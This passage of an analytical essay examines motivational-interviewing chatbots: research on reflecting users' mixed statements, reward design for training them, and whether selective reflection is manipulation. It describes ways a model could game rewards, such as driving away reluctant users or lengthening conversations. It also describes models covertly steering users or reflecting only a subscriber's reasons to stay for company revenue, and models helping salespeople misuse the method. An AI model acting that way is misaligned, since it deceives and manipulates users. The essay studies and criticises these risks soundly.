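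Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, automated the first job. They had GPT-4o divide transcripts of smokers talking to a chatbot into utterances and label each one, using the previous five turns as context. Four people then labelled ten of the transcripts, which contained 241 client utterances. The overall agreement on client utterances was 0.67 on a scale called kappa, where 0 is the agreement that chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement 40 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to:

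0.40 + 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.80

On that assumption, two coders would disagree on one utterance in five. Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it can't detect mistakes that both coders make.

CAMI classifies the client's stage of readiness to change instead of classifying each statement. It was right 93 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 89 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B. But GPT-4o also played the clients and wrote their lines to fit an assigned stage, so real people's ambivalence is probably harder to read.

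Most systems let the model choose what to reflect without a separate step for that decision. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) describes a system that adds one. The system keeps a record of the client's goals, problems, experiences and plans. Before each reply, GPT-4o writes a short strategy that states whether to question, affirm, reflect or summarise, which entries in the record to focus on, and what missing detail to ask for. GPT-4o bases the strategy on the five most similar moments from a small set of human counselling sessions.

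This is a convenient place to control selective reflection because a developer can read the strategy before the model writes the reply. The record for each problem includes the harm it does and the need to improve it. For the model to reflect both halves of the Sunday-night message, the record would also need to include what the user gets from drinking.

Models write fluent reflections, so the danger in the third job is that they add too much. In the clinic sessions, between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. At one point the client says that he never smoked or drank until he graduated and was more into sports. All three models replied that he had made a deliberate choice, and one called it "a real commitment to your health and well-being". A deliberate choice is a fair guess, because he had just agreed that he hadn't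 wanted to drink like his father, but the model added the commitment to health.

For the fourth job, a developer could adapt a check that Ali and colleagues built. A second copy of GPT-4o read each reply before the smoker saw it and rejected any that might encourage self-harm, including smoking. The chatbot then tried again, up to five times, and in the study it always produced an acceptable reply within four attempts. The same loop could reject replies that attribute to the user something they never said.

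### Scores on simulated clients

Researchers have tested three of the main methods only on simulated clients, which are language models playing people with a given history and problem.

CAMI relies on prompting and involves no training. Yang and colleagues ran 190 sessions with each version of the counsellor and counted how often the simulated client ended up motivated to change. With GPT-4o, the rates were:

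| Version of the counsellor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A description of motivational interviewing only | 31.5% |
| Chooses counselling techniques before replying | 37.9% |
| Also infers the client's stage | 38.4% |
| Also searches for a topic that matters to the client (full CAMI) | 53.1% |

Inferring the client's stage added almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from the search for topics, which helped the counsellor find the concern listed in the simulated client's profile as the reason to change. This result is useful for deciding what to ask about, but it provides little evidence about which half of a mixed statement to reflect.

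In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to plan each reply. It writes private notes on what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, and how much they trust the counsellor, then recommends a technique. A larger model reads the notes and writes the reply.

Counsellors don't write down their thoughts as they speak, so there was nothing to train such a model on. The researchers had a language model write notes proposing the thoughts behind what counsellors said in 110 demonstration sessions. They kept a set of notes if GPT-4o's reply was closer to the counsellor's real one with the notes than without them. They trained the planner on the resulting examples, about 31,000 in all, and then used reinforcement learning to reward notes for having the right format, matching the reconstructed thoughts and being coherent.

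With the planner, the counsellor succeeded with 47 to 50 per cent of simulated clients, depending on which larger model was used, compared with 51 to 53 per cent for CAMI. It was also much faster, taking about 5 seconds a turn compared with 33 to 47 for CAMI. But none of the three rewards depended on how a client responded. A planner trained this way learns to copy the choices of the counsellors in the demonstrations, including any habits they had in choosing which side to reflect.

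Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, came closest to training a model on choosing which statements to reflect. They trained a coach and a simulated client against each other. At chosen points in a conversation, the coach wrote three replies, the client wrote three responses to each, and the conversation continued along every branch. Another model scored each of the coach's replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, drawing out change talk and handling sustain talk.

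The value of a reply was its own score plus half the average value of the coach's next replies. Suppose that one reply scores 3 and leads to replies worth 5 on average, while another scores 4 but leads to replies worth 2:

3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5

4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

The first reply is better, although it looked worse at the time. Long and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply in each pair it is trained on. They used a pair only if one reply was at least as good as the other on all three qualities and better on at least one, so the coach couldn't gain by sacrificing empathy for change talk. They trained the client on the reverse preferences, which favoured messages that the coach handled badly.

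Across four kinds of simulated client, the trained coach averaged 4.24, and GPT-5.5 with the full scoring rules in its prompt averaged 3.99. Only 0.3 per cent of the coach's sentences were mistakes such as arguing or giving unrequested advice, compared with 12.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. With ambivalent clients, who most resemble the Sunday-night user, GPT-5.5 did slightly better overall. The same judge supplied the training signal and scored this comparison, which favours the trained coach. A human practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies, but these were the pairs whose two replies the judge had scored furthest apart.

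The judge's instructions also define "softening sustain talk" unusually. They recommend a double-sided reflection for an ambivalent client and treat taking sides as an error. The top score for handling sustain talk goes to replies that honour the client's reasons not to change and leave room to say no. This training would therefore push a model toward one of the two Sunday-night replies that mention both halves, and away from the sleep-only reply. It shows that developers can train a model to follow a detailed policy on reflection, though this policy is closer to even reflection than to Miller's.

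### How easily simulated clients give in

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust success rates like CAMI's. It compares an ordinary simulated smoker with a stricter one that reveals its reasons only when the counsellor asks for them. The strict client will discuss next steps only after it has voiced at least one reason to quit and one reason to smoke, and its recent change talk then clearly outweighs its sustain talk. The table shows how often each counsellor got the client to commit to quitting.

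| Counsellor | Ordinary client | Strict client |
|---|---|---|
| Argues with and confronts the client | 89% | 0% |
| The chatbot that Ali and colleagues built | 94% | 23% |
| The same chatbot with access to the simulator's own state | 100% | 99% |

A counsellor who did nearly everything wrong still persuaded ordinary clients nine times out of ten. A model trained to succeed with such clients would learn very little about which statements to reflect, because almost any approach persuades them.

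The strict simulated client separates good counsellors from bad ones partly because the researchers built the principles of motivational interviewing into its rules. It must refuse, or argue for smoking, whenever the counsellor breaks those principles, so the confrontational counsellor's score of zero is not evidence that confrontation fails with people. The best counsellor also received information that no real client provides, such as which stage the simulator had reached.

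Both kinds of client also invented facts about themselves. Zhu and colleagues had each client talk to the same chatbot and compared what the clients said with their written profiles. The ordinary client made something up in 55 per cent of its turns and the strict one in 47 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for real smokers. Even when reflections match what such clients said, a model may learn little from them about how people describe their own lives.

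### Results with people

Ali and colleagues tested their chatbot on 106 smokers, who each talked to it once, typically for about 19 minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a long prompt that the engineers revised repeatedly with experienced clinicians. One revision instructed it to delay planning until the smoker produced less sustain talk.

A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. Quitting mattered slightly more to them, but their readiness to quit had not changed significantly. Change talk made up 59 per cent of the smokers' combined change talk and sustain talk, compared with 53 per cent in a collection of good human counselling demonstrations.

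The study had no comparison group. The researchers mostly selected people with low confidence, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time even without any intervention. The participants were also paid and may have wanted to please the researchers. Some of the rise may be real, since an earlier, partly scripted version produced a rise of 1.3 in a different group. But confidence predicts quitting and is not the same as quitting, and the study did not isolate the effect of what the chatbot reflected.

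Zeng and Nakano compared several chatbots by assigning 192 people to talk to one of them for a single session, either about diet or about anything they wanted to change. People in the open-topic group averaged 3.88 statements of change talk per session both with the system that wrote out its strategy and with a simpler chatbot given only a few sample dialogues.

The two systems had identical averages, but their conversations were very different. With the simpler chatbot, 83 per cent of the change talk came after it had given advice, as when someone agrees to try a suggestion, compared with 1 per cent for the system with explicit strategies. In the diet conversations, the system with explicit strategies also drew out about twice as much change talk.

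Even so, users said they felt more motivated after talking to the chatbot that gave advice. Zeng and Nakano see this as a sign of overreliance on AI. It may be, but the users may also have found the advice useful. Nobody checked later which group had changed more.

### What a reward might teach

Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation both need a score for each reply. A model can easily do well on any of the obvious scores without reflecting the right statements.

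The simplest reward, a count of change talk, is a poor choice because the amount of change talk alone does not predict how people do afterwards. It would also have given the same score to Zeng and Nakano's two systems, although one drew out people's own reasons and the other mostly collected agreement. A model could exploit this reward by making the conversation longer, or by reflecting reasons to change one at a time and waiting for "yes" after each.

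Rewarding a model for reducing sustain talk seems more promising, because sustain talk predicts outcomes better, but a model can reduce it without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two models talk to the same Sunday-night user. The first asks about Sundays, and the user gives six reasons to cut down and two to drink. The second changes the subject whenever Sunday comes up, and the user gives four reasons to cut down and none to drink.

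| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to cut down | 6 | 4 |
| Reasons to drink | 2 | 0 |
| Percentage of change talk | 75% | 100% |

The second model scores better on sustain talk and on the percentage, but the user may be just as attached to drinking as before and have learned not to mention it. A model could score equally well by driving reluctant users away, since users who leave the conversation produce no sustain talk. Zhu and colleagues' strict client partly guards against this, because it won't move on until the counsellor has heard a reason to smoke.

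A judge with detailed rules is harder to exploit, but the health coach's training shows that it can still happen. Under those rules, the coach scores low if it asks an emotional client about reasons to change, and the client, which was trained jointly with the coach, learned to send more emotional messages. Before the joint training, 80 per cent of the client's messages were ambivalent and 14 per cent were mainly emotional. After eight rounds, 14 per cent were ambivalent and 83 per cent were mainly emotional. The coach therefore got plenty of practice with distress but much less with the mixed feelings that selective reflection is meant for. The balance partly recovered in later rounds.

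Two other measures have similar problems. Rewarding complex reflections encourages a model to add meaning to what the user said, which models already do far more often than the psychiatrist did. Rewarding high user ratings would probably have favoured the chatbot that gave advice, whether or not it helped people in the long run.

### A reward with a penalty for invention

A developer can avoid several of these traps by scoring the reply itself and ignoring how much change talk follows. One candidate is:

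reward = C + 0.3 × G × D − 2 × I

- C is the share of the user's main points that the reply reflects, from 0 to 1.
- G is 1 if the user has chosen a goal, and 0 if they haven't.
- D is +1 if the reply ends on a reason for that goal, and −1 if it ends on a reason against it.
- I is the number of claims about the user that they neither made nor clearly implied.

The table applies this to the four Sunday-night replies and adds a fifth, which changes one word: "Drinking is the only thing that gets you through Sunday night, and it's ruining your life." D has no effect in the column without a goal.

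| Reply | C | D | I | Reward with no goal | Reward if the goal is to drink less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, then sleep | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sleep, then Sunday | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Sleep only | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sunday only | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sunday, then "ruining your life" | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

Before the user has chosen a goal, the two replies that cover both halves tie for first place, so training favors neither order. Once the user has said they want to drink less, the reply that ends on sleep scores highest. The exaggerated reply scores lowest in both columns. The penalty of 2 is large enough that no inaccurate reply can outrank an accurate one.

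The figure of 0.3 determines how strongly the model steers, but it doesn't come from any study. At 0.25, the sleep-only reply and the sleep-then-Sunday reply would tie. Raising the figure puts more weight on direction, as Miller would want, and less on covering everything the user said, whereas Rogers would have set it to zero.

A developer could train a model by sampling several replies to each message, scoring them and using the better and worse ones as preference pairs. The messages should include some with unusual goals, such as coming off sleeping tablets. Otherwise, the model might learn to favour whatever sounds healthy and ignore the goal the user chose.

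A model could score well on this reward by repeating every message almost word for word, which users would soon find irritating. The reward would also penalize useful guesses. "You dread Mondays" would count as an invention even if it were exactly what the user was trying to express. A developer could exempt guesses that the model presents as questions, such as "Do you dread Mondays?"

The judge that counts inventions will also make mistakes. People should check a sample of its decisions throughout training, especially those on the highest-scoring replies, since any replies that exploit its mistakes are likely to be among them.

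### A trial of the reflections themselves

Researchers can score a model's replies to check whether it has learned to reflect selectively, but they would need a trial with people to find out whether users benefit. The simplest trial would recruit adults who have said they want to drink less, so that the goal is their own, and randomly assign them to two versions of the same chatbot.

When a user gives a reason to change and a reason not to, both versions of the chatbot would reflect both. The selective version would put the reason to change last and ask about it. The even version would randomize the order and divide its questions equally between the two sides. Both would use the same underlying model and have the same tone, reply length, facts and advice, and handling of emergencies. A third group could receive a short leaflet about drinking, to test whether either chatbot helps more than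 the leaflet does.

Coders who don't know which version they are reading should first check a sample of conversations to confirm that the two versions differed in which side they favoured but were equally accurate and warm. If the versions were nearly the same, finding no difference in their effects would be uninformative.

The main outcome should be how much people drink six months later. The researchers should ask about drinking as rarely as possible, since the surveys may reduce it. Their analysis should include everyone assigned to each version, even people who left after one message. Otherwise a version that drove away its most reluctant users would seem to work better than it did. Participants could also report whether they felt understood, whether they felt pushed, and whether they were glad of what they had decided.

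The effect is likely to be small, so the trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the expected difference, measured in standard deviations. For a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation:

16 ÷ 0.1² = 1,600

If a quarter of the participants didn't answer at six months, the researchers would need to start with about 2,130 in each group. Few trials of human counsellors could be that large. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, following one policy with half of them and another with the rest, without the fatigue or personal preference that can affect how a counsellor applies each policy.

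The recorded conversations would also help show whether what people say causes change or only reveals it. If the selective version reduced both sustain talk and drinking, Miller's theory would have its strongest support so far. If it reduced sustain talk but not drinking, the model would have changed only what people typed.

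## Is selective reflection manipulation?

People in that trial would first sign a consent form. A developer who gave an ordinary chatbot the selective policy might not tell users about it. A user who found out later might feel tricked, even if every reply had been accurate and drinking less had done them good.

The objection is that a user who describes mixed feelings believes the model's replies reflect what they said, when the model reflects only some of it, under a policy designed to move the user toward a particular conclusion. The user talks more about those parts, reaches the conclusion and thinks it was their own idea. If the model argued for drinking less, the user could recognise the argument and disagree. But when the model reflects "Drinking is ruining your sleep", it is repeating the user's own complaint, so the user has nothing to disagree with.

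Critics object to what Miller values most in motivational interviewing, which is that people hear the case for change from themselves. The conclusion a client reaches may also concern their identity as well as a habit. Maagaard and Nielsen (2025), in *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity*, studied how first sessions of alcohol treatment can reframe a client's identity, and treat the therapist's part in this as an ethical matter.

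### How the method's founders answered

Miller (1994) raised the charge of manipulation himself in *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention*. He described people as varying in their readiness to change, and therapists' strategies as ranging from passive to coercive. In his view, ethical concerns arise when the strategy seems not to match the person's readiness. He placed motivational interviewing in the middle of the range because it draws out people's own motivation by making them notice that a behaviour conflicts with something they value more.

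He then separated what people describe when they call the method manipulative from the condemnation the word carries. As a description, it could mean that the method changes behaviour, that it does so in people who haven't asked to change, or that it may work through processes that aren't immediately apparent.

None of these is enough alone to make an influence wrong. A dentist's reminder card changes behaviour, a paramedic treats people who haven't asked for help, and few patients could explain how their antidepressant works. The combination is more worrying, and it applies to the Sunday-night user, who has named no goal and can't see the policy that shapes the replies.

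In *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?*, Withers (1995) asked whether any of this sets the method apart from other psychological therapies, and suggested judging therapy's goals separately from its means. Another commentator, Seager, saw the dispute as a continuation of an old conflict between behaviourism and psychoanalysis. In *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, Miller (1995) replied that it is hard to judge a method apart from its goals and setting. He added that a clearer understanding of why the method works would help the discussion.

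Withers's distinction between goals and means is the more useful contribution. An insurer's chatbot can pursue a bad goal by honest means, for example by openly steering injured people back to work before they are ready. If a chatbot secretly steers a smoker toward quitting, as the smoker wanted, the goal is good but the means are questionable. Miller is right that the goal affects the overall verdict, but people can still criticise the means, just as most patients would object to a doctor who lied to them for their own good.

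In a 2009 article, the founders of motivational interviewing (MI), Miller and Rollnick, answered the charge more firmly by including tricking people in their list of things that MI is not. They had met trainees who expected to learn something like post-hypnotic suggestion. They replied that MI draws out motivation people already have, and that if someone has none, "MI cannot manufacture it". In the same article, they also write that the counsellor responds selectively to change talk and tries to weaken the client's defence of the status quo.

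Both statements can be true, but the first doesn't protect ambivalent people, who have motives on both sides. The Sunday-night user has a reason to drink and a reason to stop, so a listener could strengthen either one without creating a new motive. Someone with passing doubts about a good marriage likewise has some motivation to leave it, which a listener could strengthen.

Black and Helgason describe the danger as poor deliberation. A counsellor who reinforces the reasons for one choice may play down good reasons against it, and the client may then decide without properly considering them. They discuss the reply that even proficient counsellors often fail to change people, which suggests that the method works only on motives people already have. They find this inconclusive, because it doesn't show that nobody was manipulated, only that some people weren't. Settling a particular case would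 require knowing what the client valued before the conversation.

Thirty years of research have supplied some of the understanding Miller asked for. In *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller (2025) consider it clear that counsellors influence the balance between change talk and sustain talk. They thereby concede some of what critics meant when they used "manipulative" descriptively. They address theoretical and methodological criticisms in this article and promise a later article on the ethical criticisms, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

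### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes several theories and finds difficulties with all of them. The three most relevant to selective reflection differ on whether it is manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A chatbot that reflects selectively and never mentions it seems to fit this definition, because the user sees each reply but has no reason to look for what it left out.

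It is less clear whether the user could *easily* find out. A chatbot user can scroll up and compare the reply with the original message, while a client in a clinic has to rely on memory. But a single omission looks like ordinary brevity, and a user would have to check a dozen replies to notice that the model kept returning to the subject of sleep.

The main problem with this account is that some manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and people usually know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. If these tactics are manipulative, a listener can be open about steering and still manipulate.

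**Bypassing reason.** On a second account, manipulation influences people without engaging their capacity to deliberate, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Selective reflection is clearly not manipulation on this account, because the user reads a reflection such as "Drinking is ruining your sleep", thinks about it and answers.

A looser version of the account counts any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. That would include following the advice to finish on the reason to change, because the order of the two halves gives nobody a better reason to stop drinking. Similarly, some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90 per cent survive than when told that 10 per cent die. But the looser version also includes dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

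Amplified reflections are more open to the charge of manipulation than ordinary ones. A counsellor who tells a client that he really can't quit, hoping that he will protest, is saying something she doesn't believe for the sake of its effect. Several philosophers define manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. Unlike a plain reflection of something the client said, an amplified reflection comes close to that, even if the client quickly rejects the exaggeration.

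Moti Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it works through the person's own reasoning. Massimo Renzo proposes that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Robert Noggle's version applies most directly to a listener. He thinks attention, like belief, can be faulty when someone focuses too much on what matters less for the choice. Anne Barnhill adds that manipulation typically leaves people worse placed to serve their own interests.

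On this account, whether selective reflection is manipulative depends on the user's goal. If the user has decided to drink less, a model that dwells on sleep directs their attention to something that matters for carrying out that decision. If they are still deciding, Sunday night matters as much as sleep, and a model that keeps passing over it distorts the choice. Even after they have decided, the model shouldn't ignore Sunday night altogether, because a plan that leaves it out will probably fail on the first Sunday.

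It is hard to say whether the reasons that count are those the user recognises, those the user would recognise after careful thought, or those the user has whether or not they ever recognise them. A developer who chose the third option could justify steering anyone toward anything the developer considered healthy. The first is safer for a model that knows little about the user's life.

On any of these accounts, the size of the effect doesn't determine whether selective reflection is manipulation. Recorded sessions give little reason to expect selective reflection to change behaviour much, so critics may overestimate its effect, but someone can try to manipulate a person and fail. A developer who hides a steering policy because disclosure might weaken it has behaved badly even if the policy has no effect.

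### Would telling the user remove the objection?

Disclosure answers the first account, since an influence that the model has explained is no longer hidden. It does less to answer the third, because a user who is told that the model will steer her toward leaving her husband, while she is still undecided, would have her attention skewed just as much. The announcement would help mainly by giving her a chance to refuse. Black and Helgason require the interviewer to explain both aims and methods, but they are not certain that even consent would make manipulation permissible.

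A counsellor's aims are easier to disclose than their methods. In an interview published as *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller remarks that when someone walks into a smoking clinic, "it's no secret what the providers' goals are". But few smokers know that the counsellor will reflect some of their statements and pass over others, and users of a general chatbot can't tell even the aim from the setting.

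A model that says "I'll focus on helping you quit" discloses its aim. It could also disclose its method by adding, "When you give me reasons on both sides, I'll mostly come back to the ones for quitting." Most users would learn neither from a paragraph in the terms of service, because they won't read it.

Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence account holds that manipulation affects a person only because they don't know how it works. An experiment could therefore test whether selective reflection is manipulation in this sense. If it works equally well after the model explains it, it isn't manipulation, but if the effect disappears, it depended on the person's ignorance and the critics were right to call it manipulation.

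Bem's self-perception theory predicts that disclosure will weaken the effect, because people infer less about their own attitudes from what they say when the circumstances explain why they said it. A user who knows that the model keeps asking about sleep has another explanation for having talked about it so much. Some users who know the policy may also resist it, bringing up Sunday night more often to correct the balance.

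Black and Helgason recommend disclosure without citing any trial that compares disclosed with undisclosed selective reflection. The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging:

- People who came to clinics for alcohol or drug treatment knew what their counsellors hoped for, so whatever benefit they got did not depend on concealing the aim. They probably knew much less about the method.
- In the replication across 39 laboratories, people who wrote an essay against their own views shifted toward what they had written, although they knew perfectly well which side they had been asked to argue. Nobody had told them that the exercise was meant to change their minds.
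- Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it without reducing its influence. The label disclosed who was speaking, but not what the speaker was trying to do.

The trial of two chatbots could include a third version that reflects selectively and explains both its aim and its method in the first reply. If this version did as well as the undisclosed one, developers would have no good reason not to disclose. If it did worse, they would know how much benefit disclosure loses, but would still have to weigh that loss against the deception.

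### Even reflection influences people too

Defenders of selective reflection can reply that every listener influences the speaker. A listener who reflects both halves of the Sunday-night message has to put one of them last. Rogers tried not to steer his clients, but Truax found that he still responded unevenly to what they said. Defenders can then argue that if influence is unavoidable, a listener may as well influence people for the better.

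People make the same argument for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that are meant to help people choose well. They argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door, so that the rival arrives late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival on purpose.

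The story shows that unavoidable influence doesn't justify intended influence. But the case against a counsellor is weaker than the case against Jones, who harms his rival for his own gain. A passenger who used the crowding to steer a stranger away from a faulty door would have done nothing wrong. Intention alone doesn't make influence manipulative. It also matters whom the influence serves and whether the person influenced would accept it.

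Listeners can also reduce influence they can't eliminate. If a model randomises which half of a two-sided reflection comes last, the order still influences each user slightly, but across many users the influence favours neither side.

If Carey and colleagues are right that a decisional balance reminded students of what they enjoyed about alcohol, the even-handed interviewers influenced the students in a direction nobody had chosen. The interviewers didn't intend this, so they weren't manipulating anyone. The counter-charge is stronger against a developer who knows about the effect and still has a model reflect both sides evenly to people who want to quit.

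Black and Forsberg conclude that practitioners should accept some risk of manipulation and discuss openly when the benefits justify that risk. They also ask critics to compare the method with what would replace it, such as usual treatment, each practitioner's own judgement, or nothing. For a chatbot, the replacement would probably be whatever tendencies training produced, which nobody chose and users don't know about either.

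### What changes when the listener is a model

Small influences add up across many conversations. Suppose a policy sways one undecided person in a thousand. A counsellor who sees 200 undecided people over a career will probably never sway anyone this way, but a chatbot that has ten million such conversations will sway 10,000 people.

Those 10,000 would also move in the same direction, because every user of a chatbot gets the same policy. Counsellors' views differ, so a client who sees one with strong views on marriage may later see another with the opposite views. If a chatbot's policy slightly favours leaving jobs or taking medication, users won't get a second opinion within the service to correct it.

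However, a model's consistency makes its leaning easier to detect than a counsellor's, provided somebody tests for it. Nobody can review a counsellor's whole career to see which remarks he tended to pass over, but a developer can send a model thousands of test messages and count which ones it passes over. Outsiders could run the same test if the developer gave them access to the version the public uses.

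The method's founders worry most about commercial interest. A diamond company once advertised for a motivational interviewer to help persuade customers to buy. In *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, Miller and Rollnick responded that the method is "never to be used" to sell products or to get people to do what benefits the provider.

Miller says he doesn't use the steering parts of the method with his children, let alone his wife, because he isn't detached enough from how things turn out for them. A company whose income depends on its users' decisions isn't detached either, though because of money rather than love.

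Suppose a subscriber writes to a companion chatbot, "I keep meaning to cancel this, but I like having someone to talk to at night." If cancelling is the target behaviour, the second half is sustain talk. A chatbot that reflects only that half and asks what the conversations have meant to the subscriber is using ordinary counselling skills to protect the company's revenue, even if every word of its reply is accurate and kind. The company might even believe that the subscriber is better off staying, so its own opinion is a poor safeguard against manipulation.

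Chatbots also lack a professional body, but they differ less from counsellors in this respect than it seems. Forsberg and colleagues point out that nobody needs permission or a certificate to practise motivational interviewing, or to claim to. The founders never trademarked the method or tried to control its use, and Forsberg and colleagues compare it to open-source software. Many practitioners do belong to licensed professions such as nursing and psychology, whose regulators can discipline them for exploiting a patient, but the diamond company's interviewer might have answered only to the company.

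### Asking models to help salespeople

A model could also spread manipulation by teaching motivational interviewing to people who want to misuse it. Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small Llama models for this risk. All are well behind the models of late 2026, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how current models behave.

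The models first took a 22-question test on motivational interviewing. GPT-4o averaged 95 per cent, GPT-4 89 per cent, both Llama models 77 per cent and GPT-3.5 73 per cent. Kong and Moon then asked each model in three different ways to use the method to sell each of ten products, which produced 150 replies. Five of the products were harmful, such as cigarettes and alcohol, and five were neutral, such as diamonds, water and books.

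Two researchers labelled the replies. They counted a refusal as ethical and any help with selling as unethical, even if it came with a warning. They disagreed on only 11 replies.

| Product | Replies | Refusals | Refusals with an ethics prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 | 62 | 74 |
| Neutral | 75 | 0 | 33 |

No model refused to help sell a neutral product. The models seem to have reacted to what was being sold, whereas Miller and Rollnick object to selling of any kind. The last column shows the results after Kong and Moon told the models to reflect on the purpose of motivational interviewing and its ethical use before answering. Refusals for neutral products then rose considerably, though the smaller Llama model still agreed to all of those requests.

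Kong and Moon also had the models classify each of the 150 original replies as ethical or unethical. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate, with 56 per cent correct, although it had the lowest score on the knowledge test. GPT-4o classified 81 of the 88 unethical replies as ethical. A program that always answered "unethical" would have been right 59 per cent of the time, more often than any of the five models.

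This second result is less alarming than it looks, because the instructions were only to judge whether a text was ethical and didn't mention motivational interviewing. Most people would see no harm in advice to listen to a customer who is unsure about buying a phone. It is objectionable only to someone who accepts the founders' rule. When Kong and Moon's ethics prompt included the method's purpose, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43 to 81 per cent.

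The experiment tested whether models would explain the method to a seller, but not what a model does when it is itself instructed to sell or to keep a subscriber. A developer could test that by giving a model such instructions, sending it messages like the subscriber's, and counting how often it reflects each half of the message.

### Developers' rules and the European ban

Two leading developers have published rules that mention selective emphasis, the central feature of selective reflection. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering include selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints.

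Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis. It also offers a test for manipulation. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution adds that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

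The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system also does all of the following, or aims to:

- It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so materially distorts their behaviour.
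- It leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. Kong and Moon mention the ban as a reason for caution because critics have called motivational interviewing manipulative when it pursues a change the person hasn't decided on.

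The table applies each text to a model that reflects mainly the user's reasons to drink less. In the middle column, the user hasn't chosen drinking less as a goal and the model doesn't disclose its policy. In the last column, the user has chosen that goal and the model has explained what it will do.

| Text | No chosen goal, undisclosed | Chosen goal, disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably a breach, since the emphasis serves a goal that isn't the user's | Allowed, since the agenda is the user's own |
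| Anthropic's constitution | Probably a breach if the user would be upset to find out | Allowed, if the replies don't misrepresent what the user said |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably outside the ban, since drinking less rarely causes significant harm | Outside the ban |

Cases where the user has chosen the goal but the model doesn't explain its policy are harder to judge. The model seems to satisfy OpenAI's rule, because it is still serving the user's agenda. Anthropic's test depends on how users would react. Many people who had asked for help to drink less wouldn't mind learning that the chatbot dwelt on their reasons to do so, but some would feel manipulated. Developers could ask them, and could avoid the problem by explaining the policy in one sentence.

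The Act is more permissive than either company's rules because its ban requires harm. Much influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call manipulation is therefore legal under Article 5, as long as it is harmless or good for people. A bookmaker's chatbot that reflected only a gambler's hopes of winning would be closer to a violation, since the losses could be serious. A court would still have to decide whether leaving out half of what someone said appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.

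The companion chatbot that reflects only the subscriber's reason to stay would break both developers' rules as worded here, because the emphasis serves the company and the subscriber would probably be annoyed to learn of it. Article 5 probably would not prohibit it, since paying for another month is hardly significant harm, but consumer protection law might still apply.
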